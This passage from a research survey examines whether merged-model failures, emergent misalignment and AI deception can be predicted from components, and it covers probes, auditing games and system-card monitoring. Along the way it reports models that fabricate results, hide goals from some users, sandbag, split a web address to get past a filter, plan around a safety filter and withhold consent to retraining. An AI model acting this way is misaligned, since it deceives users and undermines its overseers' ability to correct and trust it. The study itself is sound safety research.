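| Summarisation, translation | Above low | 12.2 |
| Code, summarisation | Middle | 11.1 |
| Instructions, summarisation | High | 11.0 |
| Instructions, translation | High | 10.4 |
| Safety, summarisation | High | 9.4 |
| Mathematics, summarisation | Low | 8.5 |
| Code, translation | Middle | 7.1 |
| Mathematics, translation | Low | 6.1 |

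The "high" pair had the larger ratio in all eight comparisons between the four "high" pairs and the two "low" ones. This is weaker evidence than eight independent successes, because the comparisons share the same few vectors. Only one of the 12 ways to assign the forecast labels to the four original tasks gives a perfect score, so the probability of getting this result by chance is 1 in 12, or 0.083, the lowest this design allows.

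The forecast was also coarse. It predicted an order but no sizes, and it did not reliably separate high from middle, getting five of eight comparisons right. It held for averages but not for every type of prompt. All eight comparisons came out as predicted on prompts about instructions, safety and summarisation, and six did on translation prompts. Only four did on code prompts and three on mathematics prompts, which is about what chance would give.

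Zhu and colleagues based the forecast on how the first four tasks had interacted with each other, not on how the model performs any of the tasks. They failed to predict the new pairs from properties of the weights or from the similarity of the training data. Interactions therefore have some regularity across tasks that helps with forecasting, but this forecast still required measurements of other combinations.

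### How the prompt format can hide an interaction

Most evaluations put each question inside a fixed template. Zhu and colleagues compared the two merges again on 60 public coding problems, both without a template and in two different templates. Without a template, the ratio for code with safety was 6.9 points higher than for code with mathematics. In the template used for fine-tuning, the difference was 0.3 points. They expected the difference to shrink in the model's ordinary chat template too, which they had not used in fine-tuning, but it rose to 12.5 points.

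Testing the merged models only in the fine-tuning template would have shown almost no difference between them. Running the code they wrote showed no clear difference either. On one benchmark, the two merges differed by 4.1 points in how far their success rates departed from what addition predicts, but the uncertainty ran from −2.4 to 12.6. On another benchmark, the difference was close to zero.

Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, found that the template matters because it makes both vectors change the model's output far more, which increases the divergence from the original model about 13-fold. The interaction itself does not shrink, but it is divided by a much larger number, so the ratio falls. The effect also depends on how many vectors are merged. With six instead of two, the same template raised the ratio from 0.003 to 0.82. Anyone using this measurement should therefore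 look at the undivided interaction as well as the ratio.

### Whether the interaction does the damage

Zhu's results suggest that interactions often aren't what ruins merged models, so missing one may matter less. Zhu took merges that had lost much of their coding ability and removed the interaction from the residual stream as the model ran, leaving exactly the activity that the separate effects would predict. The small model's coding score did not recover at all, and a 7-billion-parameter model regained at most 4% of what it had lost. The damage persisted even when Zhu removed the interaction continuously and at every position.

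The separate effects of the vectors were therefore enough to cause the failure. Similarly, in the toy example from Ji and colleagues, two specialists ruin each other's task although their interaction is zero. This result is encouraging for prediction because researchers can measure separate effects before merging the vectors, provided they also test each vector on the other's task.

A low interaction ratio does not indicate a good merge either. In the small model, the merging method that best preserved behaviour had the highest measured interaction. This did not recur in the larger model, where the ratio barely differed between methods. The distance between the merged model's internal activity and that of the separate models ranked the methods correctly at both sizes, but it can only be measured after building the merge.

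### Forecasting merges from the separate models

A forecast made before merging has to use something measurable in the separate models, such as the angle between their weight changes. In *PermDoRA*, Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues (2026) found that neither this angle nor any departure from orthogonality predicted much about how well adapters for different subjects would combine. A merging method designed to better preserve the adapters' directions did no better than plain averaging. However, their main test was too hard to be very informative, since the merged models answered only about 0.5% of the questions correctly in Llama and 1.2% in Mistral. Zhu and colleagues' weight-based forecasts also failed, which supports the *PermDoRA* finding.

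The original model's existing knowledge seems to be a more useful predictor. Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Will it Merge?*, trained 639 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B, each correcting one factual mistake. They merged each adapter with random selections of the others and counted how often the correction survived. Corrections survived more often when the original model had come close to the right answer, while the size of the weight change barely correlated with survival (0.10).

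They found the same pattern in 81 adapters for whole tasks. Merging reduced performance less on tasks the original model was already good at. This is partly expected, because a model that is 80% accurate before fine-tuning has less accuracy to lose if the merge wipes out the adapter's effect.

Rahamim and colleagues conclude that "mergeability" depends mainly on the individual adapter. Corrections that had survived every previous merge continued to survive, whichever adapters they were merged with. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (*Demystifying Mergeability*, 2026) dispute this conclusion. They fine-tuned CLIP on 20 image classification tasks, merged all 190 pairs by five methods, and found that success depended on the partner and the method. The two studies used different models and mostly different methods, so both could be right about their own setting.

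Zhou and colleagues also made the most systematic forecasts of how well two models will merge. For each pair of models they took 28 measurements, such as the angle between the task vectors and the distance between the gradients (the directions in which each model's weights would move to reduce its error on a few sample images). They used pairs drawn from 19 of the 20 tasks to learn how much each measurement should count, then forecast how well the model for the remaining task would merge with each of the others, and repeated this for every task. The correlation between forecast and result was between 0.45 and 0.70, depending on the model and the merging method, so the forecasts accounted for roughly a fifth to a half of the variation (the correlation squared). Pairs with similar gradients merged best.

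This is a real forecast because it doesn't require merging the pair in question, but the formula has to be fitted to merges of other pairs. It also ranks pairs without predicting how accurate any merged model will be. When the researchers fitted the formula to the accuracies instead, the correlation dropped to about 0.15. The formula hasn't been tested on language models, and the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) lists forecasts of this kind as future work.

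### Making the effects add

Another approach is to design the weight changes so that their effects have to add. In *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, Park and Cho (2026) do this for models that match images with text. They describe a task with a table showing how much fine-tuning changes the similarity between various pictures and phrases. For example, if fine-tuning on satellite images raises the similarity between one picture and the phrase "a satellite photo of a forest" from 0.20 to 0.31, the entry for that pair is 0.11. The table has the same shape for every model, so researchers can add tables from models with different architectures.

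Park and Cho then find a matrix A that reproduces the table in a new model. If f is the model's internal vector for an image, the edited model uses

f + αAf

where α is a fixed strength. For two tasks, A is the sum of their matrices. As long as both tables use the same pictures and phrases, the matrix for the summed table is exactly the sum of the two matrices, apart from rounding. If they use different ones, each matrix can also affect the other task's pictures, and Park and Cho give an expression for this extra effect.

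The remaining error is in the tables themselves. Tables for the same task from different models had an average cosine similarity of 0.47, compared with 0.23 for different tasks in one model, so the part of a table specific to its model is about as large as the part shared across models. Even so, a model given tables for two tasks from two other models gained 18.1 points of accuracy on one task and 11.6 on the other, which were 80% and 74% of its gains from tables measured on itself.

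*Context Parametrization with Compositional Adapters* (2025) applies a similar idea to adapters that a network generates from text. Ideally, the adapter for two texts joined together would equal the sum of their separate adapters, and the paper names the error when it doesn't.

Designs like these make it possible to predict where an error in the sum will come from. Their guarantee covers only the edit, however, and accuracy still depends on whether the sum raises the correct label's score for an image above that of a competing label. Ordinary fine-tuning has no guarantee.

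### One narrow change with broad effects

If most of the damage in a merge comes from the separate effects of each fine-tuning run, predicting it requires knowing everything that each run changes, which can be hard. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment*. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Testing the model only on programming would have revealed the insecure code but not the other behaviours.

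Diluting bad training data with good data can leave misalignment that rarely appears on standard questions. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers. On the standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. But when an instruction told the model to format its answer as a piece of Python text, the rate was 22.3% with 20% insecure code in the mixture and 25.0% with 90%. Further training on 10,000 harmless examples did not reliably remove the misalignment.

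The cue need not be technical. In another experiment the model was trained on recipes, and the 20% of recipes that involved fish contained a poisonous ingredient. The resulting model never gave a misaligned answer to a user who was bored on a road trip, but gave one 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

Here, prompts that resemble the training data expose the misbehaviour, whereas the fine-tuning template hid the interaction between task vectors. An auditor therefore needs to know what the training data was and to test the model with some prompts that resemble it and some that don't.

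For some questions, misalignment peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code in the training data and fell as the share rose further. Repeated training runs confirmed that this was not noise. A forecast that interpolated between a pure and a mixed dataset would have been wrong for those questions.

### What persona features could have predicted

Researchers later found features that explain part of this behaviour. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang et al., 2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare models before and after fine-tuning, and found several features for badly behaved characters. One of these, a "toxic persona" feature, had the most control over the misalignment and could be used to predict which models would show it. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* found that the feature whose activity had fallen most in the misaligned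 models represented a helpful assistant, and that strengthening it brought the misalignment score below 1%.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in four open models fine-tuned on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. After fine-tuning, 17% to 35% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Features for jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation became more active, and features for refusal and for being an assistant became less active. Strengthening a single feature in a well-behaved version of Gemma 3 produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, more than any fine-tuning run did. Three of the four features that had this effect in Llama match ones reported earlier in *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, so the findings seem reasonably robust.

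Even with a good catalogue of features, researchers might not have predicted the insecure-code result. Knowing that the original model had a feature for villains would not by itself have shown that training on insecure code would strengthen it. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) explains that researchers found the features involved by looking for what had changed after a fine-tuning run that they already knew had gone wrong. Vetter and colleagues found no correlation between how much fine-tuning had changed a feature and how much misalignment the feature could cause, and only a fifth of the features they selected as suspicious caused any.

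Now that the features are known, researchers can check whether a new dataset activates them before training on it. A team led by Chen proposed this in 2025, using directions called persona vectors, and *Concept Influence* (2026) credits the team with showing that the method can identify data that will produce a given persona. Mathematics problems with wrong solutions would pass a review for harmful content, but the same team found that training on them made a model more "evil", according to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026).

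This approach does less well on an experiment by Vetter and colleagues. They searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the features that cause misalignment, and found stories about villains, domination and harmful agents. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. A forecast based only on how strongly the documents activate the features would therefore have raised many false alarms. The form of the data evidently matters too, perhaps because a model learns how its own character behaves from answers to a user but not from a story about a villain.

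*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) argues that harmful fine-tuning, as well as changing the model's character, damages its ability to keep different characters distinct. If so, tracking a few persona features would miss part of what goes wrong.

Other forecasts made in 2026 do better than guessing. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) used a model's internal activity on the test questions before narrow fine-tuning to predict its detailed alignment scores afterwards. This suggests that the original model partly determines where the misbehaviour appears. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) set over 5,000 forecasting questions about 17 models, 32 fine-tuning datasets and 16 kinds of failure. Before any training takes place, its forecaster estimates the probability of each failure from the model, the training data and the test situation.

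The forecaster was significantly better than chance, and helped find harmful training examples that OpenAI's filter had missed. Editing real training data on its advice often reduced misalignment on multiple-choice questions, but the benefit for actual behaviour was unclear. Like the forecast by Zhu and colleagues, the forecaster relies partly on earlier outcomes, in this case how often each failure occurred in weaker models trained on other datasets. So researchers can now forecast emergent misalignment to some extent, but the first case would have been much harder to predict without earlier outcomes to learn from.

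### Merging models that each seem safe

Merging two fine-tuned models that each pass a safety test could still produce an unsafe model, for instance if a harmful behaviour crosses its threshold only when both weight changes are present. This could also happen without any interaction, if each change slightly weakens the model's tendency to refuse and only the total is large enough to matter. In that case, measuring how close each model came to complying would give some warning that pass/fail results would not.

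The merging experiments described here measured accuracy, the survival of corrections, or departures from addition. None tested whether models that separately refuse harmful requests still refuse them once merged, so they provide no estimate of how often refusal fails after merging. Zhu and colleagues warn against assuming that a merge is safe because one of its parts had safety training. Their results give some reason for concern, since the safety vector interacted more strongly with the code vector than the mathematics vector did, and its merge with translation had the highest ratio of all the new pairs.

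A model with conditional misalignment may seem acceptable on standard questions but already misbehave when a prompt resembles its training data. Someone who downloads an adapter and merges it into their own model may not know what the adapter was trained on, and so won't know which prompts to try.

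## Whether deception can be anticipated from its parts

Ordinary tests may well miss deception, because a model that deceives successfully gives the tester no sign of it. Suppose a manager asks an AI agent to download a report and summarise it. The download fails, but the agent writes a plausible summary anyway. When the manager asks whether it read the whole report, the agent says yes. An auditor who examined the model beforehand would want to know whether it had the parts needed for this deception and was likely to combine them.

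### Five candidate parts

According to Williams and colleagues, philosophers usually define deception as intentionally causing someone to form a false belief. Lying means asserting something one doesn't believe. The agent's "yes" fits the definition of a lie, but the agent could also deceive the manager with a true statement, such as saying it ran the download tool without mentioning that the tool failed.

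These definitions suggest at least five candidate parts:

| Candidate part | In the example | Honest uses |
|---|---|---|
| A representation of what is true | The download failed | Any accurate answer |
| A model of what the listener believes | The manager hasn't seen the error message | Teaching, tact |
| A reason to mislead | A finished task looks better than a failed one | Bluffing in a game, writing a swindler's dialogue |
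| The choice of a false or partial statement | The invented summary | Fiction, confidentiality, tactful omission |
| Keeping the story consistent | The later "yes" | Novels, role play, long documents |

A good assistant needs most of the parts of deception for honest work, so finding them in a model is little evidence that it deceives. Even a reason to mislead, the part most specific to deception, has uses in games and fiction.

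A model also might not divide the task this way. An agent might write the summary because summaries usually follow requests for them, without representing what the manager believes. Williams and colleagues also point out that it is controversial whether models have beliefs and intentions in the full sense.

Three imaginary circuits illustrate why finding concealment isn't enough. The first hides a model's ability to write malware from regulators. The second withholds the home addresses of public figures. The third withholds a diagnosis from someone with chest pain and tells them to seek emergency care. A method for finding concealment might flag all three, but a developer should remove only the one that misleads regulators.

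Some experiments detect deception by using the model's internal activity to tell deceptive runs from honest ones. Others show that changing a component changes how often the model deceives. Neither kind predicts in advance when a model will deceive.

### Keeping a secret word

Lim, Leow and Chia (2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, tested pairs of components. They gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, 100 prompts that each contained a secret word and a remark such as "needs to stay hidden". The user then asked for the word, and they counted the answer as deceptive if the model withheld it.

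They traced the model's computation with transcoders, which stand in for its MLPs and have more readable features. Starting from words such as "hidden" and "private" in the prompt, they followed the connections by hand towards the output and noted features related to secrecy, concealment or negation. They kept a feature if changing its strength flipped the model's answer. This gave 112 features. The ten most common each appeared in 55 to 95 of the prompts.

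Weakening these ten secrecy features made the model reveal the word every time it had previously withheld it. Strengthening them did not predictably increase secrecy. It made the model withhold the word in 21% of the cases where it had revealed it, but reveal the word in 50% of the cases where it had withheld it.

Two of the ten, labelled "obscuring information" and "secrets/confidentiality", each fed into six features in the circuit, while the average was 1.6. Lim and colleagues therefore expected this pair to have strong effects, and compared it with the 28 pairs that the other eight features can form:

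| Change in the model's answer | This pair (%) | Average of the other pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| From withholding to revealing, when weakened | 100.0 | 45.8 |
| From revealing to withholding, when strengthened | 17.3 | 3.7 |

No other pair had a significant effect in both directions. The reported p-values, below 0.001, seem too low for a ranking against 28 controls, since the probability of ranking first by chance is 1 in 29 (0.034). The comparison also doesn't measure the interaction between the two features, because it leaves out the effect of each one alone.

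The experiment shows causal influence, and it includes a small prediction of an intervention's effect from a circuit's structure. But it studies ordinary confidentiality. A model that declines to share a secret word hasn't caused anyone to believe anything false, so these features may have little to do with the agent's invented summary.

### Where the reasoning turns

The five settings in Merrill and Srivastava (2026), *The Point of No Return*, are closer to real deception. Nobody tells the models to deceive, but deceiving pays:

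- a card player can announce a false rank;
- a guide who earns a fee for each instruction can send someone the long way through a maze;
- a financial adviser can recommend a worse product that pays a higher commission;
- a car seller can hide or play down a known defect;
- a job candidate can claim to have a better competing offer.

The experimenters know the cards, the maze and the defects, so they can label each outcome without guessing at motives. But some honest mistakes then count as deception. A guide that misreads the maze gets the same label as one that gives wrong directions to earn more fees.

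Merrill and Srivastava used four models that all reason in writing before they act. To find the point where a model turned towards deception, they cut off its reasoning after a given sentence, generated 50 continuations and counted how many ended deceptively. They called a sentence a "commitment juncture" if the deceptive share jumped by more than 30 percentage points once it was included, for example from 20% after sentence 11 to 70% after sentence 12. Depending on the model, between 16.0% and 58.2% of deceptive runs had a commitment juncture, typically a little past the middle of the reasoning.

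They then tried to predict these junctures in a setting left out of training, measuring accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is chance). Classifiers that used only the words of the reasoning scored at most 0.54, while those that combined attention patterns with activations scored 0.70 to 0.76. The models' internal activity therefore contains a moderately strong signal that carries over between settings and that the wording lacks.

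To look for causes, they paired a deceptive sentence from the card game with an honest one the model had produced from the same point. They estimated which attention heads mattered most and copied those heads' activity from the honest sentence into the deceptive one. They kept the smallest set of heads that at least halved the probability of the deceptive sentence on validation examples. These sets contained between 8 and 128 heads, or 0.8% to 8.3% of each model's total.

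They then tested the same heads in the other four settings without reselecting them. The intervention reduced the probability of the deceptive sentence by 30.7% to 77.3%, depending on the model. Intervening on random heads usually reduced it by less than 15%, though by about 27% in one model.

This is a limited advance prediction, because heads selected in one game also mattered in four unfamiliar settings. As with the coloured objects in GPT-2, the prediction is about the effect of an intervention, not about which model will deceive or when. A useful further control would be to copy activity from one deceptive sentence to another, since copying it from any different sentence that starts at the same point might make the original less likely. If the control reduced that likelihood just as much, the heads might carry the content of the next sentence whether or not it is honest.

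Making one sentence less likely doesn't guarantee an honest outcome either. Merrill and Srivastava tested outcomes in only one model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen. For each setting, they took ten unfinished runs that usually ended in deception and steered the selected heads towards honesty for the next 50 tokens. The deception rate fell in every setting, with the average dropping from 63.0% to 51.9%. So the heads have some influence on behaviour, but the model still deceived more than half the time. The researchers suggest that it can return to deception once the steering stops.

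### Before an agent hides a failure

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, studied cases much like the missing report. They gave an agent based on Qwen3-14B tasks it could not properly complete, because a tool was broken, a file was missing or irrelevant, or only a decoy file was available. The agent could admit the problem or cover it up, for instance by inventing the missing file. They trained a detector on 1,500 runs and tested it on another 500, with each set half honest and half deceptive.

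In each run they located the decisive step, where the agent first visibly did one or the other, and let the detector use only internal activity from before that step. The detector's AUROC was 0.894 with all the earlier steps and 0.904 with the last seven of them removed. Detectors also transferred between stages:

| Steps removed in training | Tested with none removed | Tested with three removed | Tested with seven removed |
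|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.894 | 0.860 | 0.899 |
| Three | 0.782 | 0.852 | 0.893 |
| Seven | 0.840 | 0.844 | 0.904 |

Across all cut-offs from zero to seven, the scores ranged from 0.782 to 0.914. Whatever the detectors pick up seems to persist over several steps. It is less clear that deception is as easy to detect seven steps early as just before the decision, because short runs drop out when they have no activity left after losing seven steps, and the remaining runs may be easier to classify.

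When Li and colleagues applied the same detectors to only the first step of a run, the average AUROC was 0.512, barely above chance. It reached 0.800 after ten steps. An auditor could not have used these detectors to predict what the agent would do when it first received the task, perhaps because it had not yet run into the obstacle and so had nothing to hide.

The researchers also steered the runs that their detector flagged. Of the 216 flagged runs that would have been deceptive, 121 (56.0%) became honest and seven became invalid. Of the 48 that would have been honest, 13 became deceptive. Overall, the share of deceptive runs fell from 50.0% to 27.0%. These figures may slightly overstate the benefit of steering, because the researchers picked the steering strength that worked best on the test runs.

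This combines early detection with causal influence. The detector gives a warning before the agent acts, but it was trained on 750 finished examples of the behaviour it predicts, and it needs the network's activity from the current run. It also doesn't separate the parts of that behaviour. It may have learned to recognise circumstances in which this agent usually makes things up, in which case a detector that used only the transcript might do about as well.

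### A detector for one part

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) instead studied one part of deception, making a statement that the model represents as false. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, on about 153,000 transcripts from 28 sources. In these transcripts, the context establishes what is true. For example, an assistant might give a wrong answer and then assure the user that it was accurate.

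They tested the probes on agents that had an ordinary task and, in some runs, a secret side task. After each action they inserted a question, such as whether the agent had done anything the user had not asked for, and compared the probe's scores for "yes" and "no". On one set of tasks, the best probe for a large Qwen model reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning.

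The probes also transferred to lies that nobody could identify from the text. Hollinsworth and colleagues used eight models fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. They asked each model about its own goal and about goals it did not have, so the same denial could be true or false. The probes' AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five models, about 0.82 for two and 0.63 for one. This is good evidence that a component identified in ordinary falsehoods also plays a role in a less familiar kind of deception.

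Much of this information was available without a probe, however. A simple score based on how likely the model was to admit the goal rather than deny it had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe. The auditor also has to ask about the right goal, because the model can't deny a goal unless it is mentioned.

One of the eight models shows how an audit could fail even if the auditor asked the right question. The model steered business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and denied doing so, but behaved normally with customers on the free tier. At a false alarm rate of 2%, the probe flagged 94% of the model's denials to business customers and only 2% of its denials to free customers. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the character the model adopts with free customers may "believe" it has no such goal. An auditor posing as a free customer would have found nothing,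 much as standard questions can miss the misalignment of a model trained on poisoned fish recipes.

The probes are not meant to detect intent or misleading truths, so they might flag the agent's "yes" in the example but miss its reply that it ran the download tool. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) examined whether each type of deception needs its own probe. In Gemma 2 9B, the probe trained for a type was among the three best at detecting it in only eight of 16 cases. Many probes did well on evasion, hoaxes and forgery, which suggests that several types share part of the signal.

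*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) compared models that deceive on instruction with models that deceive unprompted, and found that being able to detect deception does not always mean being able to control it.

### False alarms

A detector can have an excellent AUROC and still be hard to use. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification by agents had an AUROC of 0.979. With a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, it detected 56.8% of the deceptive runs. At 1%, it detected only 18.9%. (The probe read the activity of one model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed runs by another, Gemini, so it can't show what Gemini itself represented.)

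Suppose a company applies this probe to 100,000 runs of one turn each, 100 of which are deceptive. At the looser threshold, it will flag about 57 deceptive runs and 1,998 honest ones, so only one alarm in 36 will be correct. At the stricter threshold, it will flag 19 deceptive runs and 999 honest ones, so only one alarm in 54 will be correct. Longer runs are more likely to trigger a false alarm. If false alarms occur independently in 2% of turns, an honest run of 20 turns has a 33% chance of at least one.

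Many of the false alarms from deception probes may occur because deception shares parts with honest behaviour. A probe that responds to false statements could also respond to fiction, and one that responds to concealment could also respond to an assistant that properly protects a password. A high score on a balanced test, where half the runs are deceptive, is weak evidence of how often false alarms will occur in ordinary use.

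### Audits without knowing the behaviour

In an auditing game, one group of researchers gives a model a hidden behaviour and others try to discover what it is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues used a model trained to exploit the way its answers were scored and to conceal this. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). In another game, run by Taylor and colleagues (2025), prompting alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

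Games with human teams are hard to repeat, because people who have already investigated a model remember the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI investigator instead. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests. They used one adapter to give the model the behaviour and trained a second on top of it to make the model resist confessing, then added both to the model's weights.

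The investigator could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right:

| Additional tool | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| Having the model continue plain text, on many prompts | 58.0 |
| Having the model write the user's messages, on many prompts | 53.2 |
| Starting the model's answer for it, on many prompts | 51.6 |
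| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3 |

The best tools all worked by prompting. The value of internal tools depended on how the model had learned its behaviour. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models trained on documents describing the behaviour, if the training against confession was fairly weak. They made no clear difference for models trained on demonstrations. With stronger training against confession, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

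Some individual cases show why internal features are not always helpful. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, and the investigator identified this in one of 16 attempts by chatting with it. The investigator succeeded in eight attempts with sparse autoencoder features, some of which related to regulation and criticism of government, but in 15 with a prompting tool. Another model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the answers to tests. Its active features included one for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator did not work out what this meant.

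Steering towards honesty lowered the success rate partly because it made models confess to faults they didn't have, and the investigator then followed these false leads.

One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else, and no tool that examined the model's internals helped uncover this behaviour. Several of these tools used the model's activity on 50 general prompts, which may never have triggered the behaviour. Having the model write the user's messages worked much better, because it wrote messages in which the user claimed to work at Anthropic.

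These results may even overstate how well the internal tools work. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow fine-tuning leaves traces that are easier to find than those of a behaviour that develops gradually during ordinary training. But they used a fairly small model as the investigator, and a more capable one might make better use of the same evidence.

### Internal features in system cards

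Developers now also look at internal activity when they assess new models. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 report on the model's abilities and risks, describes how Anthropic monitored the model's training with sparse autoencoder features for concepts such as deception and unsafe behaviour. Anthropic regularly sampled runs and flagged those with unusually high activity in these features. It then discarded groups of runs in which the model was only reading about a concept or writing fiction about it. One would expect such false alarms if deceiving and reading or writing about deception share parts.

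In one flagged run, a feature for "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched the file system for the grading criteria. In another, a feature for guilt was active while the model emptied files because it had no tool for deleting them. The tool was missing because of a bug, so flagging this run drew attention to a fault in the training exercise. Someone had to choose which features to watch, but didn't need to suspect these runs beforehand.

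Anthropic ran probes on every transcript during most of the later training of Claude Mythos 5, which was released in June 2026. It investigated in more detail only the transcripts that the probes or other tests had flagged, using a network that translates activations into short English descriptions.

Behaviour tests found that Mythos 5 had described an image that was not there, but they did not show whether the model was mistaken or making it up. Translations of its activations repeatedly mentioned fabrication. In another case, the model's system prompt forbade internet access and a filter blocked a web address. The model wrote that it was only checking the network, but it split the address into fragments to get past the filter, and descriptions of its activations called this a trick. In both cases, the internal evidence helped to interpret suspicious behaviour that was already visible.

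Anthropic warns that these descriptions can be invented. When an investigator asked Mythos 5 about being retrained, the model calmly withheld its consent and ruled out sabotage, but the descriptions included the phrase "weighing sabotage". The topic of the conversation alone may have produced that phrase.

Different methods can also give conflicting results. When Mythos Preview deleted a test file, translations of its activations mentioned a grader at roughly 10% of the tokens, but Anthropic found no matching sparse autoencoder feature. In another run, a safety filter blocked a dangerous setting and the model planned a way around the filter. Features for secrecy and evasion were active, but the translated activations suggested that the model represented its plan as legitimate.

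Even a correctly labelled feature may not have the expected effect. In a run where Mythos Preview was searching for login credentials, strengthening a feature for "unsafe and risky code" made it stop, often with an explicit refusal. Similarly, strengthening secrecy features in the secret-word experiment often made the model reveal the word. A feature for wrongdoing may lead a model to do something wrong or to recognise that an action is wrong, so an auditor can't predict which will happen from the feature's activity alone.

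The system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Anthropic's monitoring found no long-term strategic deception, but that the model more often follows instructions in system prompts to make claims it knows to be false. Finding no long-term deception is somewhat reassuring, but how much depends on whether the monitoring would have detected it.

### Whether to audit the parts

The best argument for auditing parts is that the composite behaviour may never appear in a test. An agent might cover up a failed download only after hours of work, with an impatient manager and no visible log. Testers can't try every such combination, but they can study the parts in ordinary conversations. However, nearly every capable model will turn out to have these parts, so finding that one is missing would be more informative than finding that all are present. If a model could not represent what the manager had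 seen, it could hardly set out to mislead the manager about it. But proving that a part is missing is difficult when networks have backup components, and these studies don't attempt it.

Another argument is that models often suspect they are being tested. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model voices this suspicion significantly more often than earlier models did. Mythos 5 sometimes had internal signs of the suspicion without mentioning it. If a model behaves well only because it suspects a test, its behaviour in the test will give a false impression of how it behaves otherwise.

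Researchers can partly correct for a model's suspicion that it is being tested if they know which internal directions are related to it. Anthropic suppressed such directions in an early version of Mythos Preview and ran its behaviour tests again. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately, mainly helping users with harmful requests. Deception increased only slightly, and no conversation scored above 4 out of 10 for it. The repeated tests are more informative than the original ones, but suppression can only remove the kinds of suspicion for which researchers have found a direction. Internal activity may also depend on the situation, as it did in the model that treated business and free customers differently.

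One objection to auditing parts is that it produces false alarms. Requiring several signs at once might reduce them, such as signs of fabrication together with signs that the user expects the truth. If two detectors each find 60% of deceptive runs and flag 2% of honest ones, and their errors are independent, requiring both would flag only 0.04% of honest runs while still finding 36% of deceptive ones. But the errors probably aren't independent, because a short story about a swindler could set off both detectors. Human or automated review can remove some of these false alarms, as it did for Mythos Preview, if there are not too many to review.

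A more serious objection is that nobody knows how models combine these parts. The models that wrote proofs in Lean could still apply single rules almost perfectly after losing the components they needed to combine rules. Deception could also depend on components that researchers cannot find by studying honest tasks. The heads from the card game offer some hope, since they affected deception in several settings and might belong to a common mechanism. But the researchers found them by studying deception directly, and would not have found them by cataloguing honest skills.

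Researchers could test advance prediction more directly. They could map the candidate parts in several models using only fiction, teaching, confidentiality and other honest tasks, then forecast which models would hide a failed download, and under what conditions, before giving any of them the download task. The studies described here all start from examples of the deceptive or hidden behaviour, from a list of suspicious concepts, or from a model that someone has deliberately given something to hide.

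## Whether tool misuse in long tasks can be anticipated from its parts

An AI agent works in a loop. The model reads its context and writes an action, such as a command or a message. A program carries out the action and adds the result to the context, and the model then chooses its next action. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, describe this loop with functions that, slightly simplified, are

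aₜ = π(hₜ)

Eₜ₊₁ = f(Eₜ, aₜ)

Here hₜ is the context at step t, including the agent's earlier actions and the tools' outputs, π is the model and aₜ is the action. E is the state of the environment, such as files and websites, and f determines how the environment responds.

Interpretability methods study the network, but the environment and tools that respond to its actions lie outside it. To predict an agent's fiftieth action, a researcher would need to know how the first 49 had changed the environment and what the tools had returned. A different tool result at step 3 can change every later input, so even a complete account of the model is not enough to predict the run. Estimating the success rate of the whole task by multiplying the success rates of its steps is also harder to justify here, because the difficulty of each step depends on what the agent did before it.

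### A disclosure made of harmless steps

Suppose a shop manager asks an agent to read the notes on next month's rota, summarise them and send the summary to the team. The notes mention that Dana can't work on Tuesdays because she is having chemotherapy. The manager is allowed to read the file, the summary is accurate, and the agent sends messages to the team every week. But by carrying out all three steps, the agent tells all of Dana's colleagues that she has cancer.

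Checking each tool separately would reveal nothing wrong. The disclosure requires both private content and the wrong audience. If the notes had contained only shift times, or if the summary had gone only to the manager, the same steps would have been harmless.

Some relevant facts may not be available to the model. If someone added an outside supplier to the team's mailing list last year, the agent will send Dana's diagnosis to the supplier too. The model's internal activity would be the same with or without the supplier on the list, so no study of the network could predict this part of the harm.

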